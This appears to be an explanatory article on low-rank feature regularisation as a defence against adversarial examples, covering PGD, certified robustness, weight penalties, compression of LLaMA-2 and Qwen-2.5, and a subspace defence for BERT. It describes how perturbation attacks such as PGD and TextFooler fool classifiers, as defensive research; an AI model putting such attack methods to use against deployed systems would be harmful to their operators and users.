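# Low-rank feature regularisation and adversarial robustness

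## What adversarial robustness and low-rank features mean

Low-rank feature regularisation is a way of training a neural network that pushes its features, the network's internal descriptions of its inputs, towards a low-dimensional linear subspace. Its purpose is adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly to cause an error. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) proposed a version that adds a penalty on the features, called the LR regulariser, and trains only on images that have not been attacked. The method applies dimension reduction, a much older practice, to defending classifiers against attacks.

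### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

An image classifier passes an image's colour values through a sequence of layers to compute a score for each class, then predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed enough to make the classifier get it wrong, but too little to change its true class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual illustration. GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

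Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is only about εm√n. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. For a sum over all of them, the attacker's changes shift the result about 55 times as far as typical random changes.

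The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public ranking of robust classifiers.

A digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly rescales these values to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, regardless of how the other values change. Radii are comparable only on a common scale. The panda perturbation's ε of 0.007, for example, was measured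 on GoogLeNet's own input scale, where it corresponds to one level of an 8-bit image.

An ℓ2 radius limits the total change to an image. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker can shift a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by the full eight levels has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well over the 0.5 limit. In general, a guarantee for ℓ2 radius ε yields a guarantee only for ℓ∞ radius ε/√n, where n is the number of values. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) aims to improve this conversion. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the radius.

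### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss L, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct label y. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input x so as to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, shows which way to move each value. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the signs of this gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its position after each one. For an ℓ∞ radius, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

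xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, θ the network's fixed parameters, α the step size, and Π the projection that returns the image to the permitted region around the original x. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. For example, with a radius of eight levels and a step of two, a colour value of 120 reaches 128 after four steps if the gradient keeps the same sign. A fifth step takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. For an ℓ2 radius, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

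PGD in this form is a white-box attack because it uses the gradients of the network it attacks. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another.

The strength of PGD depends on where it starts, how many steps it takes and how its successes are counted. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points inside the permitted region, because a search that follows local slopes may stop at a poor maximum. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Some images on other networks withstood thousands of steps, and the long-standing recommendation for evaluating a defence is at least 1,000. Sanyal's doctoral thesis, *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021),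 showed that a network can misclassify an image at one step and classify it correctly again a few steps later. An attack that checks only the final image therefore misses any success that a later step reversed.

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to generate new perturbed versions of the training images throughout training, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss over the data, where the worst case for each image is the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can produce.

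### Feature vectors, rank and the variance ratio

The low-rank approach acts on a network's intermediate activations. If we split a network at some layer, the first part turns an input into a list of m numbers, the activations of that layer, and the second part turns those numbers into class scores. The list is the input's feature vector at that layer. Sanyal and colleagues used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two sizes of a common image network, whose feature vectors just before the final layer have 512 and 2,048 entries respectively. They also worked with a feature vector of 16,384 entries from an earlier layer of ResNet-18.

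The activation matrix A has n rows and m columns, and each row is the feature vector of one of the n examples in a dataset. Its rank is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains every row. The feature vectors all lie on a line through the origin if the rank is 1, and in a plane through the origin if it is 2.

Exact rank is a poor description of real features, because the slightest irregularity raises it. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the matrix give a graded account. The square of σ₁ is the largest total that one can obtain by projecting every row onto a single direction and adding up the squared lengths. The square of σ₂ is the largest total along any direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. The rank p is the number of singular values that are not zero. The variance ratio for a chosen r is the share of the whole that the r largest account for:

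variance ratio = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₚ²)

The effective rank is then the number of singular values needed to reach a stated ratio, such as 99%. Features are low-rank, in the loose sense used here, when this number is much smaller than m.

A layer with three activations and a dataset of four inputs are enough to see the calculation:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
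| Input 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Input 4 | 4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Each row is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), the multipliers being 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a small pattern (0, 0.1, −0.1) added to rows 1 and 4 and subtracted from rows 2 and 3. The two patterns are perpendicular, and so are the two columns of multipliers, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, −1, −1, 1). That makes it possible to read off the singular values without a computer:

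- σ₁ = √(1 + 4 + 9 + 16) × √(1 + 4 + 4) = √30 × 3 ≈ 16.43
- σ₂ = √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) × √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.28
- σ₃ = 0

The squared singular values are 270, 0.08 and 0. The matrix has rank 2, but its four points in three dimensions lie almost on a line. The variance ratio for r = 1 is 270/270.08, or 99.97%, so the effective rank at the 99% level is 1.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the points lie close to a line. If the small pattern is made ten times larger, the first row becomes (1, 3, 1) and the second (2, 3, 5). The points now stray visibly from the line, yet the ratio for r = 1 is still 270/278, or 97.1%. Part of the reason is that all four points sit well away from the origin on the same side. Subtracting the average row from each of them, as statisticians do when they compute variance, lowers the ratio to 45/53, about 85%. Sanyal and colleagues define the ratio on the activation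 matrix without this subtraction, so a large average feature vector can raise it on its own.

### Why reducing dimension can remove noise

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classic method of dimension reduction. It subtracts the average from a set of vectors, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, keeps the first r and discards the rest. In the table above, the first such direction is (1, 2, 2). Projecting the first row onto it turns (1, 2.1, 1.9) into (1, 2, 2), and the other rows lose their small deviations in the same way. This removes noise if the deviations were measurement error, but it removes useful information if they distinguished one class from another. PCA does not use the class labels, so it discards the deviations in either case.

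Projecting data onto a low-dimensional subspace removes much of its random noise. If each of n values has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the noise vector has length about σ√n. Projecting it onto a subspace of dimension r reduces that length to about σ√r, because the noise spreads evenly over all n directions and the subspace contains only r of them. The projection barely changes a signal that already lies close to the subspace. Awasthi and colleagues make this argument for images. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, and they report that 200 principal components reconstruct it with little error. The same projection would cut random noise to √(200/1,024), or about 44%, of its length.

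Sanyal and colleagues apply this intuition to neural networks. They argue that dimension reduction keeps the factors that separate the classes and has a "denoising effect", so a network whose features occupy a low-dimensional subspace should be harder to disturb. However, the calculation assumes noise with no preferred direction. An attacker who knows the subspace can place the whole perturbation inside it, so that the projection removes nothing. In a network, the attacker also perturbs the image, and the earlier layers transform that perturbation before it reaches the features.

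### Empirical and certified robustness

Testing whether the intuition holds for real attacks requires measuring robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the radius. As Croce and colleagues note, computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead.

Empirical robustness is the accuracy that remains under the particular attacks tried. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because every input on which an attack succeeds is vulnerable, and some of the others may be vulnerable to a better attack. Weak attacks, such as those with too few steps or a badly chosen step size, inflate the figure. So does gradient masking, in which the gradients provide no useful direction for finding adversarial examples even though they exist. For this reason, Croce and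 colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four different attacks, each applied to the images on which the earlier ones failed.

Certified robustness means having a proof that no attack within a certain distance of a given input, called the certified radius, can change the network's prediction. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an input may be robust even when a method fails to prove it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such methods, describes the usual test, which finds the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class within the radius and certifies the input if that lead is above zero. Computing the lead exactly is too slow for large networks, so most methods underestimate it and may fail to certify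 inputs that are in fact safe. Some certificates hold only with a stated high probability, including those from randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD breaks 300 of these, its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. If a verifier certifies 450 images at the same radius and in the same norm, the certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, because 150 images have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof of robustness. A new attack might break 100 of them and lower the empirical figure to 50%, but no attack could lower it below 45% unless the certificate were wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this relation to check its own certificates by running AutoAttack and confirming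 that the empirical accuracy stays above the certified accuracy at every radius.

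## Other ways to reduce dimension inside a network

The LR regulariser penalises the distance between a network's features and a low-dimensional subspace, which training adjusts together with the network. Even without this penalty, a network may have low-rank weight matrices, sparse activations, features that lie along a curve, or a narrow middle layer. Of these, only the narrow layer guarantees low-rank features, and it affects training differently from the regulariser's penalty. Much of the published evidence on "low rank" and robustness concerns weights, so it doesn't automatically apply to features.

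### Why low-rank weights are not enough

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix to produce one number per unit, the pre-activation, and then applies a nonlinear function to each of these numbers. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the weight matrix has rank r, the pre-activations of a whole dataset have rank at most r, or r + 1 if the layer also adds a bias. The ReLU can then raise the rank again, as in this small example from Sanyal's thesis:

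| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Input 2 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |

A feature matrix with rows (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) has rank 1, because the second row is −1 times the first. The ReLU changes the rows to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which raises the rank to 2. A rank-1 weight matrix maps every input to one line through the origin, and the ReLU bends that line at the origin. In this example, inputs on one side end up along (1, 0, 1) and inputs on the other side along (0, 1, 0). In a large layer, each combination of active and inactive units can send its inputs into a different subspace, and the features together span all of these subspaces.

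Sanyal also measured the effect in a real network, first reducing the pre-activation matrix to rank 100 by setting all but its 100 largest singular values to zero, then applying the activation function. The resulting matrix had full rank, with a 101st singular value of 49 and a 1,000th of 7.9. Its 100 largest singular values accounted for 94% of the sum of squared singular values. Most of the features' spread therefore stayed within 100 directions, but the effective rank at the 99% level was above 100.

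Low-rank features do not require low-rank weights either. For example, a layer whose weight matrix is the identity has full-rank weights, but if its inputs are positive and lie on a line, it passes them on unchanged and its features have rank 1.

### Sparse features and curved features

A feature vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Sparse features can still have full rank. Suppose a layer has four units and each of four inputs activates a different one with strength 1. The activation matrix is then the 4 × 4 identity matrix. Each row is as sparse as a non-zero vector can be, but the rows are perpendicular, so the rank is 4. All four singular values equal 1, so the variance ratio for r = 2 is only 50%. By contrast, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has no zeros but has rank 1.

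Sanyal and colleagues connect sparsity and low rank in their conclusion, where they suggest that features need not be sparse themselves as long as they are sparse in some basis. For example, the vector (2, 4, 4) has three non-zero entries in the layer's own coordinates, but only one if the first axis runs along (1, 2, 2). Low rank is a stricter condition, because the same few coordinates must be enough for every input. In the identity matrix, each input uses a different coordinate, so the matrix has full rank even though each input's features are sparse.

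A curved set can have a rank much higher than its intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the position of a point on it depends only on the angle, but a circle centred on the origin has rank 2. For eight evenly spaced points on such a circle with radius 1, both squared singular values are 4, so the variance ratio for r = 1 is 50%. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) also depends on a single number, t, but it has rank 100. A network could therefore store its inputs along a one-dimensional curve and still have features that are not close to lying in any low-dimensional linear subspace.

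Sanyal and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the dimension of the linear subspace, which can obscure this point. Their penalty measures distance from a flat subspace, so finding a simple curved arrangement lowers the penalty only if that arrangement also fits into few linear dimensions.

### Bottleneck layers and the gradient

The most direct way to obtain low-rank features is to pass them through a narrow layer. Sanyal and colleagues built such a network for comparison by adding a linear layer with no activation function. The layer's q × q weight matrix W̄ is the product of a q × r matrix and its transpose, so the layer's output always lies in a subspace of dimension at most r.

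During training, the gradient of the loss travels backwards from the class scores to the earlier layers, and in this network it has to pass through W̄ on the way. For the weights Wⱼ of an earlier layer,

∂L/∂Wⱼ = (∂L/∂z) · W̄ · (∂a/∂Wⱼ)

where a is the feature vector that enters the bottleneck and z the one that leaves it. Multiplication by a low-rank matrix removes every component of the gradient that lies outside the matrix's subspace. The LR regulariser instead computes its penalty on a side branch, which projects a copy of the features onto the learned subspace, while the features themselves continue unchanged to the next layer. The gradient that reaches them is a sum: the ordinary gradient of the classification loss plus the gradient of the penalty.

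A two-dimensional example shows how the bottleneck network differs from the LR regulariser. Suppose the matrix keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, and the classification loss has gradient (3, 4) with respect to the features. In the bottleneck network, the earlier layers receive (3, 0), so they get no information about the second coordinate, even if it is more useful for telling the classes apart. With the LR regulariser and a feature vector of (2, 1), the penalty is the squared distance from the first axis, 1² = 1, and its gradient is (0, 2). If we ignore the separate term that controls the length of the features, the earlier layers receive (3, 4) + (0, 2) = (3, 6), so the penalty changes the gradient for the second coordinate but does not delete it.

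Sanyal and colleagues believe this explains why their bottleneck network was less robust than the regularised one, and sometimes less robust than the standard network, which has the same architecture but neither the bottleneck nor the regulariser. Early in training W̄ is still close to arbitrary, so it may cancel directions that the network needs. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by adding the bottleneck only after the features had formed, but it is consistent with the bottleneck's capacity. On CIFAR-10 the final layer computes ten class scores, so it can respond to at most ten directions of the features before it. A bottleneck of rank 100 just before that layer excludes no classifier that the network could otherwise have expressed, so any difference must come from the course of training.

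Another comparison in Sanyal's thesis suggests that the bottleneck discards more information than the LR regulariser. Three ResNet-50 networks were trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes. A linear classifier was then trained to predict the 100 fine classes from each network's features. Its accuracy was 52% with the standard network, 48% with the LR regulariser and 38% with the bottleneck.

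A bottleneck stays in the network after training and projects the features of every input, including attacked ones. The LR regulariser uses its side branch only during training. Its penalty shapes the features of the training images, but no component forces the features of an attacked image back into the subspace at prediction time.

### Penalties on the weights

Low-rank weights are a different property from low-rank features, but they might make a network more robust for separate reasons. In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) begin with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w · x and predicts one of two classes from its sign. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can shift this sum by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If all clean data lie in a subspace, the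 part of w perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on clean inputs, but an attacker can still exploit that part. They prove that projecting w onto the subspace leaves clean accuracy unchanged and cannot reduce robustness, provided that the projected vector is at least as sparse as the original. They measure sparsity as ‖w‖₁ divided by the Euclidean length of w.

They describe this condition as "not very demanding", but it can fail in simple cases. Suppose the data lie in the plane where the three input values add up to zero, and w is (1, 0, 0). The projection of w onto the plane is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which gives every clean input the same score as w does. But its absolute values add up to 4/3, compared with 1 for w, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by a third more. The projection never helps an ℓ2 attacker, because it cannot lengthen w. So even for a linear classifier, whether reducing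 the dimension helps depends on the attacker's norm.

In neural networks, penalties on the weights can replace a projection. Penalising the sum of the absolute values of a weight matrix's entries favours sparse weights. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, is a standard substitute for rank because training can reduce it gradually. It penalises all singular values equally, so the smallest reach zero first. An alternative that takes less compute penalises the absolute values of the entries in the product of all the weight matrices.

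The experiments used two small networks, one with five hidden layers of 20 units each for classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, and a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The attacks included single-step and 20-step gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. At this radius, attacks changed the predictions for nearly all the images that the standard networks had classified correctly. The 20-step attack, PGD, used a step size of 0.005, so it could move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

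Both the sparsity penalty and its combination with the nuclear norm substantially reduced the attacks' success on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness improved as Langenberg and colleagues increased the nuclear-norm penalty on the second convolutional layer while keeping the sparsity penalties fixed. Clean accuracy fell at the same time:

| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 90.4% |
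| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.4% |
| Sparsity penalties only | 89.2% |
| Sparsity penalties, nuclear-norm weight 0.05 | 86.2% |
| Sparsity penalties, nuclear-norm weight 0.1 | 86.1% |
| Sparsity penalties, nuclear-norm weight 0.5 | 84.0% |

Langenberg and colleagues used adversarial training only as a benchmark. Their penalised networks were trained without it and were less robust than the networks trained with it. They offer no certificates. Their results also leave the role of rank uncertain. A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks a layer's largest singular value along with the small ones, and the largest singular value is the most that the layer's linear part can stretch a perturbation. A penalised layer may therefore be more robust because its weights are smaller overall. The sparsity penalty adds to the uncertainty because, on its own, it also lowered their measure of rank in the first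 layer of the MNIST network.

Conversely, they found that adversarial training, which includes no penalty on rank, made some weight matrices sparser and lower in rank. The effect was clearest in the first layer of the MNIST network and weaker in the convolutional one. This is a correlation, and they conclude that low rank and sparsity "do not fully explain the success of adversarial training".

Stable rank normalisation limits both the largest singular value of each weight matrix and its stable rank, which depends on the relative sizes of the singular values but not on the overall scale of the matrix. Sanyal developed the method to make networks less prone to memorising noise in their training data. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is the reciprocal of the variance ratio for r = 1, applied to weights instead of activations.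 A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.56. Halving all but the largest singular value reduces the stable rank to about 1.14, although the exact rank is still 4.

Sanyal and colleagues later tested stable rank normalisation as a defence, again without adversarial training or certificates. Under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a standard ResNet-50 classified 31.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Stable rank normalisation raised this to 37.6%, far below the figure they report for the LR regulariser. Spectral normalisation, which limits only the largest singular value, raised it to 43.8%. At 20/255, the two normalisation methods scored 18.4% and 18.1%. Each method used the settings recommended in its original paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stable rank. However, it provides no evidence that lowering the stable rank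 of the weights helps beyond limiting their size.

### Low-rank compression in recent work

Researchers are now interested in low-rank weights mainly as a way to compress networks. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries to store. If its rank is 100, it is the product of a 1,000 × 100 matrix and a 100 × 1,000 matrix, which together have only 200,000 entries.

*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares image networks that have low-rank weights, with and without an additional regulariser for robustness. The attacks were Jitter, Mixup and an ℓ2 version of the single-step gradient attack. The networks with the regulariser kept significantly more accuracy in all of these tests.

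The same work includes a transfer attack from an uncompressed network of the same architecture. Low-rank training was an effective defence against this attack because it had moved the weights far enough from those of the uncompressed network. Any other change that made the two networks different enough could have the same effect, and an attacker with access to the compressed network would not face this obstacle.

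In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) studied the compression of two families of large language models, LLaMA-2 (2023) and the somewhat newer Qwen-2.5. They replaced the weight matrices of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with low-rank approximations, using three methods: plain singular value decomposition (SVD); FWSVD, which weights parameters by importance; and BASEL, which selects directions by their relevance to the task. For each method, they kept just enough of the largest singular values to make up 70%, 50% or 30% of the sum of all singular values.

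The attacks came from AdvGLUE++, a ready-made collection of altered texts. Its creators had produced them with programs that misspell words or replace them with near-synonyms, so that the meaning largely survives but models tend to err. Asante and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, between the original texts and the altered ones. In the last three columns of this table, the figures are for 70%, 50% and 30% in that order:

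| Task | 13B model, uncompressed | 7B model, uncompressed | SVD | FWSVD | BASEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 18.8 | 0.1 | 17.3 / 19.6 / −3.5 | 15.4 / 30.2 / 5.9 | 3.5 / 13.5 / −0.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 37.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 / 9.9 / 1.6 | 5.6 / 13.6 / 4.8 | 5.6 / 11.2 / 2.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 / −3.2 / 13.4 | 25.5 / 22.9 / 10.0 | 18.2 / 6.4 / 17.7 |

They conclude that compression generally improves adversarial robustness. All nine compressed models had a smaller drop than the original on QQP, and seven did on SST-2, but six had a larger drop on MNLI.

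A small drop is also weak evidence of robustness. A model that guesses between two answers and is right half the time has no drop, but it is less accurate than a model that falls from 90% to 70%. The negative values in the table come from models that did better on the altered texts than on the originals, which is hard to interpret as resistance to attack. The uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model had smaller drops than the 13-billion-parameter one on all three tasks, so a smaller drop does not require low-rank weights.

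Every model was tested on the same altered texts, so the experiment does not measure how well an attacker would do by searching for changes that fool a particular compressed model. Such an attacker might do much better. Asante and colleagues did not use adversarial training and did not certify robustness. They suggest that compression helps because it removes small singular values and so reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest. But this leaves the largest singular value in place, so an attacker who can change the matrix's input in the direction it stretches most gains as much as before.

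### Penalising the nuclear norm of the features

A nuclear norm penalty can be applied to features by adding λ‖A‖∗ to the loss. Here A is the activation matrix, ‖A‖∗ is the sum of its singular values, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This penalty has the same target as the LR regulariser, but Sanyal points out several difficulties with it.

Computing the singular values for a whole training set after every update would take far too long, so in practice one applies the nuclear-norm penalty to small batches of examples. However, low rank within each batch does not guarantee low rank across the training set. For example, if each batch contains a single feature vector of length 1, every batch has a nuclear norm of 1, whatever the vector's direction. The penalty is therefore the same for 1,000 identical vectors as for the rows of a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, although the full activation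 matrix has rank 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Larger batches reduce the problem, but each may still occupy a different small subspace. The LR regulariser avoids this by comparing every batch with the same learned subspace.

The nuclear norm also depends on the size of the features. Dividing an activation matrix by ten divides its nuclear norm by ten and leaves its rank unchanged. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its features at one layer and enlarging them again at the next. The LR regulariser has an extra term to prevent this.

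Without adversarial training or a certificate, Sanyal tried the batch version with five values of λ, from 0.0001 to 1. With λ = 0.001 the network performed about as well as one with the LR regulariser. The other four values led to either useless test accuracy or much lower robustness. The thesis presents this as a drawback, since users would have to search for the right value. But because a rather different penalty on the same features can also produce the measured robustness of the LR regulariser, the effect doesn't seem to depend on the details of the algorithm.

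### Learning a subspace for clean signals

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined a penalty with a projection that stays in the network. They worked with BERT, a language model from 2018, and attacks that alter words in a text. For each text, they took the feature vector that BERT passes to its classifier and computed the difference between this vector before and after an attack.

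The singular values of the clean features fell quickly, as did those of the differences between attacked and clean features. Those of the attacked features, which combine the two, fell more slowly. Zheng and colleagues infer that clean features and perturbations each occupy a small subspace, and that the two subspaces overlap little. If so, projecting onto the clean subspace would remove most of the perturbation. The singular values support this inference only indirectly, because they don't measure the angles between the subspaces. In a more direct test, projecting attacked features onto the leading directions of the clean ones improved accuracy under attack.

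Their defence learns the projection during training. One linear layer reduces the feature vector h to r numbers, and a second expands these into a vector ĥ of the original length, which then goes to the classifier. The loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · HSIC(ĥ, h − ĥ)

L_adv is the adversarial training loss, which the full method includes. The middle term is the squared distance between the features and their reconstruction, similar to the distance the LR regulariser penalises. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other, and it is zero only if they are independent. Here it discourages dependence between the part of the features the network keeps and the part it discards. Principal component analysis makes the two parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

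Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and news articles (AG News). TextFooler, one of their attacks, looks for the words that matter most to the model's prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the prediction changes. The table gives accuracy under this attack, for ordinary training, for the full method and for versions that lack one component:

| | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
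|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| Without the projection | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Without the independence term | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Without adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |

The full method scores 46.3% on SST-2 in the main comparison and 43.6% in the test of components. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets.

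The version without adversarial training is the most relevant to low-rank features. It raised accuracy under attack from 5.3% to 45.5% on IMDB, and by 26 and 30 points on the other datasets. This is evidence that restricting features to a subspace can help even if the network never trains on attacked examples. However, adding the projection to adversarial training without the independence term raised accuracy by only 7 points on IMDB and 4 points on AG News, and lowered it by 3 points on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the projection, but these figures suggest that the projection needs the independence term to help much.

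Accuracy under attack was highest with subspaces of 5 to 10 dimensions and fell above a certain threshold, which is consistent with the extra directions letting perturbations through. In a separate comparison of projection designs with ten dimensions, adding a ReLU to the two projection layers reduced accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 28.8% to 18.4%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity destroys the subspace's linear structure, the same effect that lets a ReLU turn rank-1 pre-activations into rank-2 features.

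This design succeeds even though its gradients pass through a low-rank product, as they do in the bottleneck network that Sanyal and colleagues found inadequate. One possible reason is that BERT already has useful features from pretraining, so an untrained projection does less damage. The reconstruction term also sends a gradient directly to the features, without passing through the classifier.

All these figures are empirical, and the method comes with no certified guarantee of robustness. TextFooler and the other two attacks query the model and observe its outputs, so uninformative gradients alone would not make them fail. However, they were general-purpose attacks, and none searched specifically for word changes whose effect lies inside the retained subspace, where the projection offers no protection. On duplicate-question detection, the defence reached 34.1% under TextFooler, while a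 rival method that extracts a robust subnetwork from BERT reached 47.2%.

### One subspace for each class

The methods above place the features of all classes in one subspace. Another family of objectives gives each class its own small subspace and makes the different subspaces perpendicular. Orthogonal low-rank embedding does this with nuclear norms. In its basic form, the penalty is

‖A₁‖∗ + … + ‖A_C‖∗ − ‖A‖∗

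where A₁ to A_C contain the feature vectors of the C classes and A contains all of them. The positive terms favour few dimensions within each class, and the negative term favours many dimensions overall. Suppose there are two classes with one example each. If their feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the lowest possible value. If both vectors are (1, 0), it is 1 + 1 − √2, or about 0.59.

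Maximal coding rate reduction is meant to produce a similar arrangement using a different measure, an estimate of the number of bits needed to store the features at a fixed precision. Training increases this number for the whole dataset while reducing it within each class.

Such objectives partly conflict with a low-rank penalty on the whole dataset. Ten classes with five dimensions each require 50 dimensions in total if their subspaces are perpendicular. The identity matrix is the worst case for a single shared subspace, but it is ideal for these objectives if every row belongs to a different class. Evidence that low rank within classes improves robustness therefore does not confirm that low rank across the dataset does, or vice versa.

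Making classes perpendicular separates their features but does not guarantee robustness. If all feature vectors have length 1, those of different classes are √2 apart, so an attack has to move an image's features a long way to make them resemble another class. A change of a few colour levels per pixel can still do this, even when the network separates the clean training images perfectly, because the objectives only determine where the features of those images lie. They include no attacked examples, and they do not set the limit a certificate would need on how far a small change to an image can move its features.

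## The argument from low rank to robustness

Sanyal and colleagues expect low-rank features to bring the denoising effect of older dimension reduction to neural networks without a loss of accuracy. The step from low rank to robustness rests on four premises:

1. The information needed for classification lies in a few feature directions with high variance.
2. Attacks work through the directions with low variance.
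3. Training can remove the low-variance directions.
4. The network is no more sensitive along the remaining directions than it was before.

If one of these is false, networks with low-rank features may still turn out to be robust, but the argument no longer explains why.

### The directions that separate the classes

Sanyal tested the claims about classification and about attacks in a single experiment on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. Sanyal used PGD to attack a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. After computing the principal components of the full dataset, Sanyal projected the attacked images onto the k components with the highest variance and, separately, onto the k with the lowest, for every k from 1 to 784. For each projection, Sanyal trained a linear classifier to predict the adversarial label, the wrong class that the network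 had assigned to the attacked image. Sanyal repeated the procedure with an equal number of clean images and their correct labels. Each linear classifier's accuracy on its training images indicates how much information about the label those k components contain.

Accuracy on clean images rose steeply over the first few high-variance components. Sanyal concludes that these components contain almost all the information about the digit.

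That result is about pixels, whereas the premise is about features. Better evidence comes from a test in which Sanyal and colleagues compressed the features of trained networks. They kept only the leading principal components of the feature vectors and trained a new linear classifier on them. The table gives its test accuracy:

| Network, dataset and layer | Dimensions kept | Standard network | With the LR regulariser |
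|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes), before the final layer | 2,048 (all) | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| | 10 | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| | 5 | 48% | 72% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, before the last block | 16,384 (all) | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| | 20 | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| | 10 | 61.7% | 75% |
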